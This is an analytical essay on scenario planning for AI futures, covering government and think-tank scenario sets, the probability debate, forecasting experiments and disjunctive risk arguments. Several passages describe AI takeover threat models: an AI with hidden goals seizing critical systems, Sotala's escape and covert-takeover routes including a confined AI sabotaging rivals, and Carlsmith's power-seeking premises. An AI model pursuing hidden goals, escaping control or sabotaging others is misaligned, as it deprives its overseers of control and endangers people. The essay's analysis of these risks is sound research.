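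The British government used this method in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would get on. They gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so a scenario could be chosen even if no one thought it likely.

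The office published that set in 2025 and a revised one in June 2026. The revision has six uncertainties, because reviewers pointed out that how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are different questions. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six and sorts the scenarios into three trajectories by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What happens |
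|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI disrupts less than people expected, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As above | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and malicious use spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, people stay involved in most tasks, and allies agree safety standards |
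| Transformation Economy | As above | Two American companies dominate, and AI replaces large numbers of office workers |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems during an arms race |

The office added the new Augmented Growth scenario to balance the risks with more opportunities. This is a sensible aim for a planning tool, but it is unrelated to how likely such a future is.

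The pairs are the most useful part of the set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so a reader can see that even a slowdown might be dangerous if powerful models are available to everyone. Take-Off, which combines the highest capability with the lowest security and the lowest international cooperation, has no partner that shows equally capable AI under control. A reader therefore can't tell whether the capability, the arms race or the combination causes the trouble. Any five stories will leave gaps, since six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, but this gap concerns the future that people worry about most.

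The office acknowledges another gap in its scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, though law, cost or public distrust could prevent that.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says it began with 25 factors that might alter major decisions about AI and narrowed them to nine uncertainties, looking for ones that could vary independently. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on what AI can do. It also dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because its effects would show up in other factors, such as the pace of progress and the chance of an arms race.

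The remaining nine became yes-or-no questions with fairly exact definitions. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI could make the whole research process at least three times faster. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of every competitor. Another question is whether anyone has released the weights of a very large model, so that people can run it themselves. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the USA, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

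The team went through the 512 combinations in pairs and triplets and discarded any it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without very rapid gains. It then grouped similar combinations into about ten storylines and showed drafts to a panel of 20 experts. The feedback led to some substantial changes. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, and the published scenario has an ending for each.

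The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good data and money in 2026, and the leading one bets everything on one last, huge training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases the weights of a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. Plateau's endings depend on whether a technical gamble pays off, rather than on a committee vote as in *AI 2027*. That makes Plateau harder to read as advice, and its split reflects something forecasters are actually uncertain about.

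However, the set is not independent of *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were on the expert panel, and the think tank used their group's projections of computing power as an upper bound. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

The team discarded one group of combinations for an unusual reason. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The code printed beside this rule describes the opposite pair, apparently by mistake.)

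That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, but this fraction doesn't measure how likely the removed futures are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone releases such a model, and a 40% chance that safeguards would then prevent large-scale misuse. The rule then leaves out futures with a combined probability of 20%, far more than any detailed story in the set is likely to have. A reader who took the set as a guide to what is likely would conclude that releasing powerful models nearly always ends badly, but the rule only reflects a choice not to write about the cases where it doesn't.

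The omission also affects the set's intended use. If a ministry tests a ban on open-weight models against the surviving combinations, the ban will look wise in every one that includes such models, because the futures in which it would have serious drawbacks and prevent nothing are missing. The set partly makes up for this in its Big AI scenario, where the USA moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises and a few companies end up controlling the market. Still, because its scenarios were chosen for relevance, the set is most reliable for testing policies against the dangers it was designed to cover, and less reliable for judging the drawbacks of those policies.

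### How many scenarios, and which looks like the forecast

Writers of scenario sets disagree about how many scenarios to include. Wack decided in hindsight that six were "far too many". The Centre for Future Generations thought that about ten would cover the range without overwhelming readers. To make them easier to remember, it groups them in pairs and presents just two variables, the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is.

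The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, chose four storylines for the emissions scenarios it published in 2000. Its *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines* explains that an even number helps to avoid the impression that one case is central or most likely. The writers wanted more than two storylines to show that the future depends on many forces. According to the IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*, they also looked for the smallest number that would still make policymakers test their plans against a wide range of futures.

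A set with an even number of scenarios has no obvious middle one, but readers can still look for one. The British set has five scenarios in three trajectories, and in the middle trajectory AI progress continues on current trends. Readers looking for an official forecast will probably treat that trajectory as the forecast. Having four or six scenarios instead would make little difference if they were still grouped as "slower", "as now" and "faster".

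Wack thought planners should include the expected future even though, in his experience, this "surprise-free" scenario rarely comes true. He found that managers feel threatened by a set containing only unfamiliar futures and reject it. Slow Burn may provide the familiar future for British officials who doubt that AI will change much. The Centre for Future Generations states that there is "no business-as-usual scenario" and that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, because existing AI is already enough to change how people work. That may well be right, but the lack of a quiet future in its set isn't evidence that such a future is unlikely, since the Centre chose which scenarios to include.

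Overlap is another problem when a set is read as a list of rival forecasts. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the world could move from one to another. Its outlook for Transformation Economy mentions that AI might fully automate AI research soon after 2030, which would turn that scenario into something like Take-Off. Overlap does no harm in a planning exercise, but it matters when a reader adds up probabilities. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of resembling Transformation Economy at some point, a 20% chance of resembling Take-Off, and a 15% chance of doing both in turn. The chance of at least one is 35%, but a reader who adds the first two figures will get 50%.

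### The dispute over probabilities

Six modelling teams developed the IPCC's four storylines into 40 scenarios, which the IPCC described as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The writers agreed that there could be no best guess and that people would differ about which storylines were more likely.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who advised the writers, had urged them to include probabilities. Morgan (2010), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future*, quotes his 2001 argument that policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious the projected effects are, and will have to work out implicit ones themselves if the experts don't supply any. Some did, including a group of climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming and gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight. This turned the writers' "no preference"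 among the scenarios into a forecast they had never made.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the likeliest. Nakicenovic had led the IPCC's work on the scenarios, but that work had not covered all the outcomes. *Emissions Scenarios* leaves out futures in which the world economy collapses, because emissions might then be low and people would have more urgent worries. As with the open-weight models, these futures were possible but mattered less for the report's purpose.

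In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) make a fuller case against probabilities. They describe climate change as a problem of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts will still give probabilities if asked, but these may describe the world badly, and politicians will tend to believe the ones that suit them.

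Their alternative starts with a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and separate the runs where the policy did well from those where it did badly. They find out what the bad runs have in common and look for cheap ways to protect against it. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

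An invented example shows why that is useful. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and prevents £20 billion of damage in a future like Take-Off, but nothing otherwise. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of such a future is above 5%. An official who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore agree to buy it without settling their disagreement. If the measure cost £8 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and they would need to settle it first.

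Lempert and colleagues accept that their method is also subjective. Somebody has to choose the models, the range of assumptions and the policies to compare, and they advise critics to ask what the analysts left out. That question matters more with five written scenarios than with thousands of computer runs, because a policy that succeeds in all five has been tested against only five cases, all chosen by the scenario writers.

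### The case against the detailed story

In a 2010 talk, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, restated a critique of scenario storylines that he and David Keith had published in 2008. Adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people, and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. In their view, scenarios therefore tend to make people overconfident and narrow the range of futures they consider, even though scenarios are meant to widen it.

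Experiments on forecasters support the first part of this claim, the conjunction fallacy. The second part, that reading scenarios makes experts' ranges too narrow, is harder to establish. Morgan shows how badly analysts once predicted American energy use in 2000, which suggests that experts' ranges are too narrow, but not that reading scenarios narrowed them. A reader who sees five contrasting stories may also react differently from one who sees a single story.

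Morgan's argument is stronger when he asks what the detail is for. The IPCC's storylines described whole societies, but most climate modellers needed only plausible emissions paths and ignored the rest. He also quotes an advocate of scenarios who lists among their advantages that they can raise or lower people's expectation that something will happen, and help to win acceptance for a forecast. Morgan calls this "very troubling (and almost certainly true)". The advocate's description also fits what Wack did at Shell. Wack turned out to be right about the oil market, but the technique would have been just as persuasive if he had been wrong.

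For a quantity such as electricity demand, Morgan prefers to set bounds. Analysts list everything that might make it very high and everything that might make it very low, and have critics revise both lists. His former student Vanessa Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. She began with economic growth of 3.3% a year in the high case and 1.8% in the low one, which would make the economy 3.7 times or twice as large after 40 years. She then made rough estimates for electric cars, air conditioning, desalination and other uses. The result is a range with no storyline, so readers have no single path to believe in. The method would be harder to apply to whether an AI will deceive its makers, because that question has no obvious scale.

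The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a set of background notes for a workshop, points out that an emissions scenario is a single line through a space of possible futures. The probability that emissions will follow exactly that line is zero, just like the probability that someone is exactly 1.8 metres tall, to infinitely many decimal places. According to the notes, this is the only strictly correct reason for not assigning probabilities to the IPCC's scenarios, and the IPCC's writers never seem to have used it. But a region of the space can have a probability above zero, so experts can estimate the chance that emissions will end up between two levels.

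### What the British scenarios could say

The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its report. It argues that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, and that scenarios help officials test their assumptions.

There is another good reason not to give the scenarios probabilities. They leave out any action by the British government so that departments can try out policies on them. A probability for Take-Off would therefore be conditional on Britain doing nothing about AI, and readers would almost certainly drop that condition when they quoted the figure. Lempert and colleagues would add that officials might then plan for the scenario with the highest probability and neglect the rest.

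However, the report already contains judgments about likelihood. The office rejected some combinations as implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability near zero. The report's main findings also include forecasts, such as that a few large companies will probably keep dominating frontier AI until 2030. A careful reader can infer that the office considers Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, less likely than some of the other scenarios. Readers who miss this may give each of the five scenarios a 20% chance.

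Leaving out probabilities makes sense when a department wants to know whether a plan would still work in Take-Off, but much less sense when the Treasury has to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. The workshop notes suggest a compromise of assigning probabilities to the three capability trajectories instead of the five stories. Forecasters can answer a broad question such as whether AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. With slightly tighter definitions, the trajectories would not overlap and their probabilities would add up to 100%. The stories could then illustrate each trajectory without having to represent all of it.

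*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how probable and how costly such events are. The teams would repeat the process to imagine and price more of the possible disasters.

Their model is an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. It describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. Nobody expects that exact attack, but insurers need the street corner and the wind direction to work out which customers would be affected and estimate the damage. That estimate doesn't depend on the attack being likely.

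The probabilities would be harder to get right. Carpenter and colleagues support the scheme with a mathematical model, and they expect it to temper excessive pessimism because underwriters would give little weight to elaborate stories about implausible events. But Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated a diplomatic break as more likely when the question supplied an invasion as its cause. Underwriters working separately from the writers would have no attachment to the story, but reading it could still sway their estimates. It would be safer to ask some of them how likely the broad type of event is before they read the detailed story.

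## Whether seeing several scenarios makes people less certain

If a detailed story can sway an underwriter's estimate, a second story about a different future might move it back. Many organisations write more than one scenario partly to avoid overconfidence in any single forecast, as Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) note in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. Psychologists and management researchers have tested the idea on students, baseball fans and transport planners, with mixed results. The results seem to depend a lot on whether people work out the alternatives themselves or read someone else's.

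### Explaining one outcome, then another

Imagining an outcome can change a forecast even when people know they are only imagining it. In a study Carroll published in 1978, participants imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election. This affected their forecasts even when they had imagined a win for the candidate they didn't want, according to *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000).

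In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that the task makes people treat the possibility as true for a while and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, so they give less attention to the alternatives. Readers of the Toronto story do much the same when they check whether each step could follow from the last.

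An obvious remedy is to have people explain a different outcome as well. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tried this with 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read reports on the seven teams in one division, and all except a control group then wrote why the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some of them also explained why another team might win. Everyone then estimated the chance that Montreal would win the division.

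| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave Montreal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| A win for Montreal | 68.6% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45.3% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51.4% |
| Montreal, then a rival of their own choice | 45.1% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64.5% |

The second explanation cancelled most or all of the effect of the first, but only if the fans found it plausible. Explaining a win for Florida did not have this effect. Florida was in its first season, and the control group ranked it last by a wide margin. A hopeful AI scenario could fail in the same way if readers agree with Max Harms that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on miracles. They may then believe in the race ending almost as firmly as if they had read only that one.

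Even the second explanations that worked only returned people to the estimates they would have given with no explanation. Those estimates may have been wrong too. The control group gave Montreal a 46% chance of winning but ranked Philadelphia slightly higher. If they thought Philadelphia was at least as likely to win, they left no more than about 8% for the other five teams, although their rankings suggested that four of those were respectable contenders.

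In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 548 students read about two fictional school football teams. Students who explained a convincing win by one team became more likely to predict that it would win. The bias disappeared if they then explained either a win by the other team or a narrow win by the same team. Hirt and Markman infer that a second explanation of almost any kind gets people to consider further possibilities.

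If so, a second catastrophe story might reduce belief in the first as much as a story with a happy ending would. It might even leave readers no more worried about catastrophe than if they had read neither. The unpacking effect should do the opposite, making catastrophe seem more likely as the list of routes grows. It seems the better guide for most readers, because they learn of a new possibility when they read about an unfamiliar route to catastrophe, whereas the football students already had the facts about both teams.

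Neither of these experiments shows that people became less sure of their own judgement. Hirt and Markman looked at this by asking 307 students whether a taste for risk makes someone a better or worse firefighter. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 13 (much better), students who explained why risk-takers would do well averaged 10.1, those who explained the opposite averaged 5.9, and those who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Students who explained two different relationships gave averages between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the average for those who explained nothing. Yet they were as confident in their answers as the other students, and they hedged about as often in their written reasons.

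### Wider ranges and higher confidence

A forecaster might predict that AI will outperform most human researchers by 2034, with a range of 2030 to 2045. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence, or how sure the forecaster feels about the forecast, from uncertainty about the possible values, which shows in the width of the range. A careful forecaster who widened the range would normally also become less confident in the 2034 date, but people don't always adjust the two together.

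In *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast quantities connected with a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. People tend to make their ranges too narrow, perhaps because they can't think how the result could fall outside them. A detailed story shows them how, and because of the conjunction fallacy they find the story more probable than they should.

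Suppose a manager is 90% sure that next year's market share will be between 18% and 22%, when past changes would justify a range of 12% to 28%. After reading a vivid story about a price war, the manager lowers the bottom of the range to 13%, and after reading one about a rival's bankruptcy, raises the top to 27%. The manager overrates both stories but ends up with a better range. This is partly luck, because the effect of overrating the stories won't necessarily match the initial overconfidence. A manager who had started with a sensible range could easily have ended up with one far too wide.

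The idea is also harder to apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because a single probability has no range to widen. If a story raises a reader's estimate from 2% to 15%, the reader is less certain that things will go well but also more worried. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous AI really is, which a story's vividness doesn't show.

The evidence that seeing several scenarios widens people's ranges is limited. According to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Schoemaker's study had no control group. The students might have widened their ranges simply because they had spent longer on the problem.

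Kuhn and Sniezek did include a control group. They had 186 students forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next 50 years. Some students first read one scenario, others read two, and the control group read none. Reading any scenario made students more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

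Phadnis and colleagues call these results contrary, but Schoemaker measured ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's finding is about confidence. In their experiment, the number and type of scenarios did affect the students' uncertainty about the possible values. Learning about more possible outcomes can also make a person feel better informed. Someone who reads five AI scenarios may therefore take more futures seriously and still feel more confident of picking the right one.

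### Transport experts before and after a workshop

Students forecasting the murder rate have little at stake and rarely know much about the subject. Phadnis and colleagues ran their experiments on people who knew their subject, in three workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies invited carriers, shippers, planners and others to help decide which freight projects to fund over the next 30 years.

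A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts said in an online survey whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then emailed each expert one randomly assigned scenario to read beforehand. On the morning of the workshop, the experts discussed their scenario with others who had read the same one, then judged the investments again. After lunch, the groups watched videos of every scenario, compared their conclusions, and judged the investments a third time.

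Between the first round and the last, experts at a state transport department changed 55% of 343 judgements, altering either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Experts at a port changed 70% of 285. But average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain and 0.5 means a coin toss. Even so, the number of judgements in the 80–90% confidence band rose from 45 to 71, while the bands on either side shrank.

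The port's experts also shifted their judgements towards what their own scenario favoured. Of the judgements that changed after they worked with one scenario, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments that the group had voted useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had voted wasteful. The experts who were most certain at the start changed fewer of their judgements, about 36% at each workshop, compared with overall rates of 56% and 71%.

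Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, because the agencies wanted every expert's views for their own planning. The large number of changes is therefore hard to interpret. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and several hours of discussion with colleagues could change their minds even without a scenario. Chance can't easily explain why the changes followed the scenarios, but the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so a persuasive colleague could have raised both the vote for an investment and its later rating.

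Before and after the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts instead chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money without choosing the projects yet, the most flexible. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23% of choices.

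This is a sensible response to not knowing which future will arrive, but a measure of confidence could miss it. After reading a set of AI scenarios, an official might be just as confident as before, but in a plan that leaves more room to change course. However, the experts had help that a set of scenarios doesn't give its readers. In the discussion they had to sort investments into those that were useful in most scenarios and those that depended on one future, and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was. Someone reading alone would have to think of making these comparisons without being prompted.

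### Best case and worst case

Contrasting scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The figures varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for the following week. Twenty-three students saw only the graphs. The other 45 also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

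Without scenarios, the students' forecasts were wrong by an average of 16.9 units. The average error was 24.3 units with mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 with strongly worded ones. Forecasting software that used only the past figures had an average error of 10.7. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Goodwin and colleagues worked out from the students' answers how much the students expected demand to vary, and 402 of the 408 estimates were too low, with no significant difference between the groups. Students who had read the scenarios still rated their usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5.

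People who extend a graph by eye tend to give too much weight to the last point, and the scenarios made this worse. For the less erratic products, a final week 10 units above the average raised students' forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest figure (the reviews after a good week, the supplier dispute after a bad one) and discounted the other. The researchers didn't measure attention directly, so other explanations are possible.

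One objection is that the experiment treated all the scenarios as irrelevant. A computer had generated the demand figures without using them, so any forecast other than 125 counted as an error. In real life, a warning that a key part may run out is a good reason to forecast lower sales. But every student who read such a warning also read a reason to expect higher sales, and demand in one random week is a poor basis for choosing between them.

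AI news could have a similar effect on readers of a scenario set. Someone who reads both a fast and a slow scenario might come away surer of the fast one if there has just been a scientific breakthrough, or of the slow one after a disappointing product launch.

In two related experiments, reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül, Önkal and two others asked participants to assume that one scenario was true and then forecast product demand and a stock market index. Participants who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and felt more confident about them, even though that scenario described a different world and shouldn't have mattered. As Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020) explain in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, seeing a worst case raised forecasts for the best case, and seeing a best case lowered forecasts for the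 worst case.

If AI scenarios work the same way, putting a hopeful ending next to a catastrophic one could make readers expect each to be more extreme. This is separate from how likely they think each ending is. A reader might think the catastrophe less likely after seeing the alternative and still picture it as worse than if they had read about it alone.

### Writing a scenario and reading someone else's

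Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies where alternative scenarios lowered people's confidence, the participants had written the scenarios themselves, while in those where confidence rose, the researchers had supplied them. They suggest that people may find their own alternatives more plausible and relevant. The pattern comes from only five studies, which also differed in their tasks and measures. The later experiments by Goodwin's group fit it, since the researchers supplied the scenarios and found no drop in overconfidence.

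Writing an alternative scenario doesn't always change people's predictions, however. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to write either a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic scenario for completing a piece of coursework, and then to predict when they would really finish. Those who wrote a worst case predicted they would finish 1.4 days before the deadline, about the same as the 1.5 days predicted by those who wrote a best case. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. In a later experiment, students wrote both a best and a worst case, and their predictions still didn't differ significantly from those of students who had written no scenario.

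The students may have ignored their worst cases partly because they found them implausible, as the baseball fans did with Florida. But a fourth experiment, with 98 students who were about to file their tax returns, asked some of them for a pessimistic scenario that was also plausible. These students rated their scenarios as plausible but still ignored them.

The researchers then showed each of these tax scenarios to another student, who had to guess when its writer would really file. Readers of an optimistic scenario guessed 21.6 days before the deadline on average, and readers of a pessimistic one guessed 6.4. The readers had also seen the instructions telling the writer which kind of scenario to write, so they should have realized that the tone was no evidence about the writer's habits. The tone still moved their guesses by about two weeks. Among the writers whose filing dates the researchers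 could check, the two groups did not differ significantly in when they filed.

Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers ignored bad outcomes because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacles. The readers had no such stake. Carroll's participants also had little control over who won the election, and imagining a result did affect their forecasts. Most people who read about AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because they didn't write the story and have little control over what AI companies do. An engineer who writes a scenario in which their own safety tests fail may be more like the students with coursework to finish.

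In a more recent study, presented in 2020, Önkal and colleagues asked 118 people to make individual forecasts after reading either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios. They then formed 59 pairs, each with one person from either side, and asked each pair to agree on a forecast. Both the outlook of a scenario and the strength of its wording affected the individual forecasts. In the pairs, the effect of strong wording on one side depended on how strongly the other side's scenario was worded. Pairing people this way is closer to how the public comes across AI stories, since someone who has read one scenario may end up arguing with someone who has read another.

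Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, studies how people build scenarios. In a controlled experiment that simulated a planning exercise, participants assigned extreme values to forces that might shape the future, under different wordings that included "probable" and "plausible". Derbyshire wanted a version of the method that makes planners expect surprises, and reports that the adaptation works. The study would help a team decide how far apart to set its scenarios, but it doesn't test how readers interpret the finished set.

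The experiments closest to how the public reads AI scenarios are those in which people read a text written by someone else. They give little reason to expect that reading several scenarios will make people less certain. But they used short texts about ordinary quantities, such as phone sales, and a long story about an unfamiliar technology could affect people differently.

Hirt and Markman's results are more encouraging, but they apply to people who work out an alternative for themselves. A publisher could prompt this by stopping the story before its ending and asking readers to write down what else might happen. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it offered prizes for new branches of *AI 2027*. Writing a branch may well have made entrants less certain of the original, if they found their own version plausible, but most of the audience only read the story.

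## Arguing that many routes lead to the same catastrophe

Few readers will think of alternatives to a story themselves, so the writer can list some. In a disjunctive argument, the writer uses the story to make one route to the outcome concrete, then adds other routes that would each be enough to produce it. A critic who rules out the story still hasn't refuted the general claim.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is written for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" It sorts every event in which AI kills all or almost all humans into five kinds and illustrates each with a story. Either nobody meant to kill, or the intention came from a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. In the story about states, countries let drone fleets guard their borders and retaliate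 automatically, and small violations escalate into a world war. In the story where nobody meant to kill, robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber human voters, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve. A reader who rejects the story about robot voters as absurd still has four other kinds of event to consider.

### Several routes at each stage

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who studied AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, took up the disjunctive argument to answer a particular criticism. Critics said that the case for AI risk relies on a series of events that all have to occur: the AI has to escape, then become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. In 2016 Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that a step can happen in more than one way. For example, there are four ways in which AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

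- Someone discovers how to run general AI on computers that are already far more powerful than it needs, so thousands or millions of copies appear at once.
- AIs design faster hardware, which lets them design the next generation sooner.
- AIs design more intelligent AIs, which do the same in turn.
- Companies and governments gradually hand over work and decisions because machines are cheaper.

These can also happen together, and preventing one of them leaves the rest.

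Two years later, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala applied the same idea to other stages. He agreed with the critics that the usual story, in which a superintelligent AI escapes from its makers and conquers the world, has a lot of burdensome details. But the AI may not need to escape. Its owners might release it because they want to make money, are sure it is safe, or are dying and have nothing to lose. It might also stay officially confined while running a company whose managers dare not ignore its advice. Sotala sketched four stories, each made by choosing one option at each stage.

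| Story | Where the AI's power comes from | How it becomes free to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | It makes itself more and more intelligent | It escapes | A single AI gathers resources in secret, then strikes |
| The gradual takeover | People hand over one function after another | Its owners release it for economic reasons | Many AIs end up making all the decisions |
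| The wars of the desperate AIs | Skill at something dangerous, such as cyberwarfare | They escape | Weak AIs rebel early for fear of stronger ones, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Skill at something dangerous | It stays confined but in effect gives the orders | Google's strategy adviser sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world |

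Some invented numbers show why this is a good answer to the criticism. Suppose a catastrophe has three stages, with three independent ways through each stage, each with a 30% chance of happening. A story that uses one way per stage has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the chance that at least one way works at a given stage is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so the chance of getting through all three stages is 28%, about ten times the chance of the single story. A critic can therefore be right that the story is improbable even though the catastrophe is much more likely.

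There are 27 such stories. Adding up their probabilities gives 73%, which is far too high because the stories overlap.

### The same risk written two ways

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines a risk model as conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions would cause it. The disaster is therefore at most as likely as its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as its most likely condition in a disjunctive one. The page's example of a conjunctive model is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and its example of a disjunctive one is a 2022 post by Nate Soares of MIRI.

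In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises that together lead to a catastrophe by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column below is calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Chance, given the ones above | Chance that this is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 35% |
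| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 13% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8.1% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 0.3% |

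The chances in the middle column multiply to about 5%, which was Carlsmith's estimate. The right-hand column lists the chances of six ways for the world to avoid this catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, and these add up to the remaining 95%. So a conjunctive argument about disaster is also a disjunctive argument about safety, and Carlsmith rewrites his premises in that form in an appendix.

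Soares thinks humanity has to hit a narrow target to stay safe. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe was the narrow target. In his view, researchers have to find good technical solutions, the team that builds the AI has to work well enough to use them, and countries have to coordinate, among other things. Failure at any of these could lead to catastrophe. He put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive.

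Soares recognised that his argument might commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying the chances of success at each task until survival looked hopeless. He replied that the chances are correlated, because they all depend on how competently people behave. If humanity is good at one task, it will probably be good at the others too, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. It also can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many requirements he lists.

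Accounting for dependence between events can change the estimate a lot. Suppose five things must go right and each has an even chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five go right is about 3%. If they go right or wrong together because they all depend on whether governments and companies become competent, the chance is 50%.

Carlsmith and Soares reached very different conclusions because they used different probabilities, not because one wrote "and" where the other wrote "or". Anyone who gave each of Carlsmith's premises a 98% chance would reach 89% by his method. And if three things must go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 99% chance given the ones before, Soares's method puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. The choice between "and" and "or" affects which probabilities a reader has to think about, and perhaps which outcome seems to need explaining.

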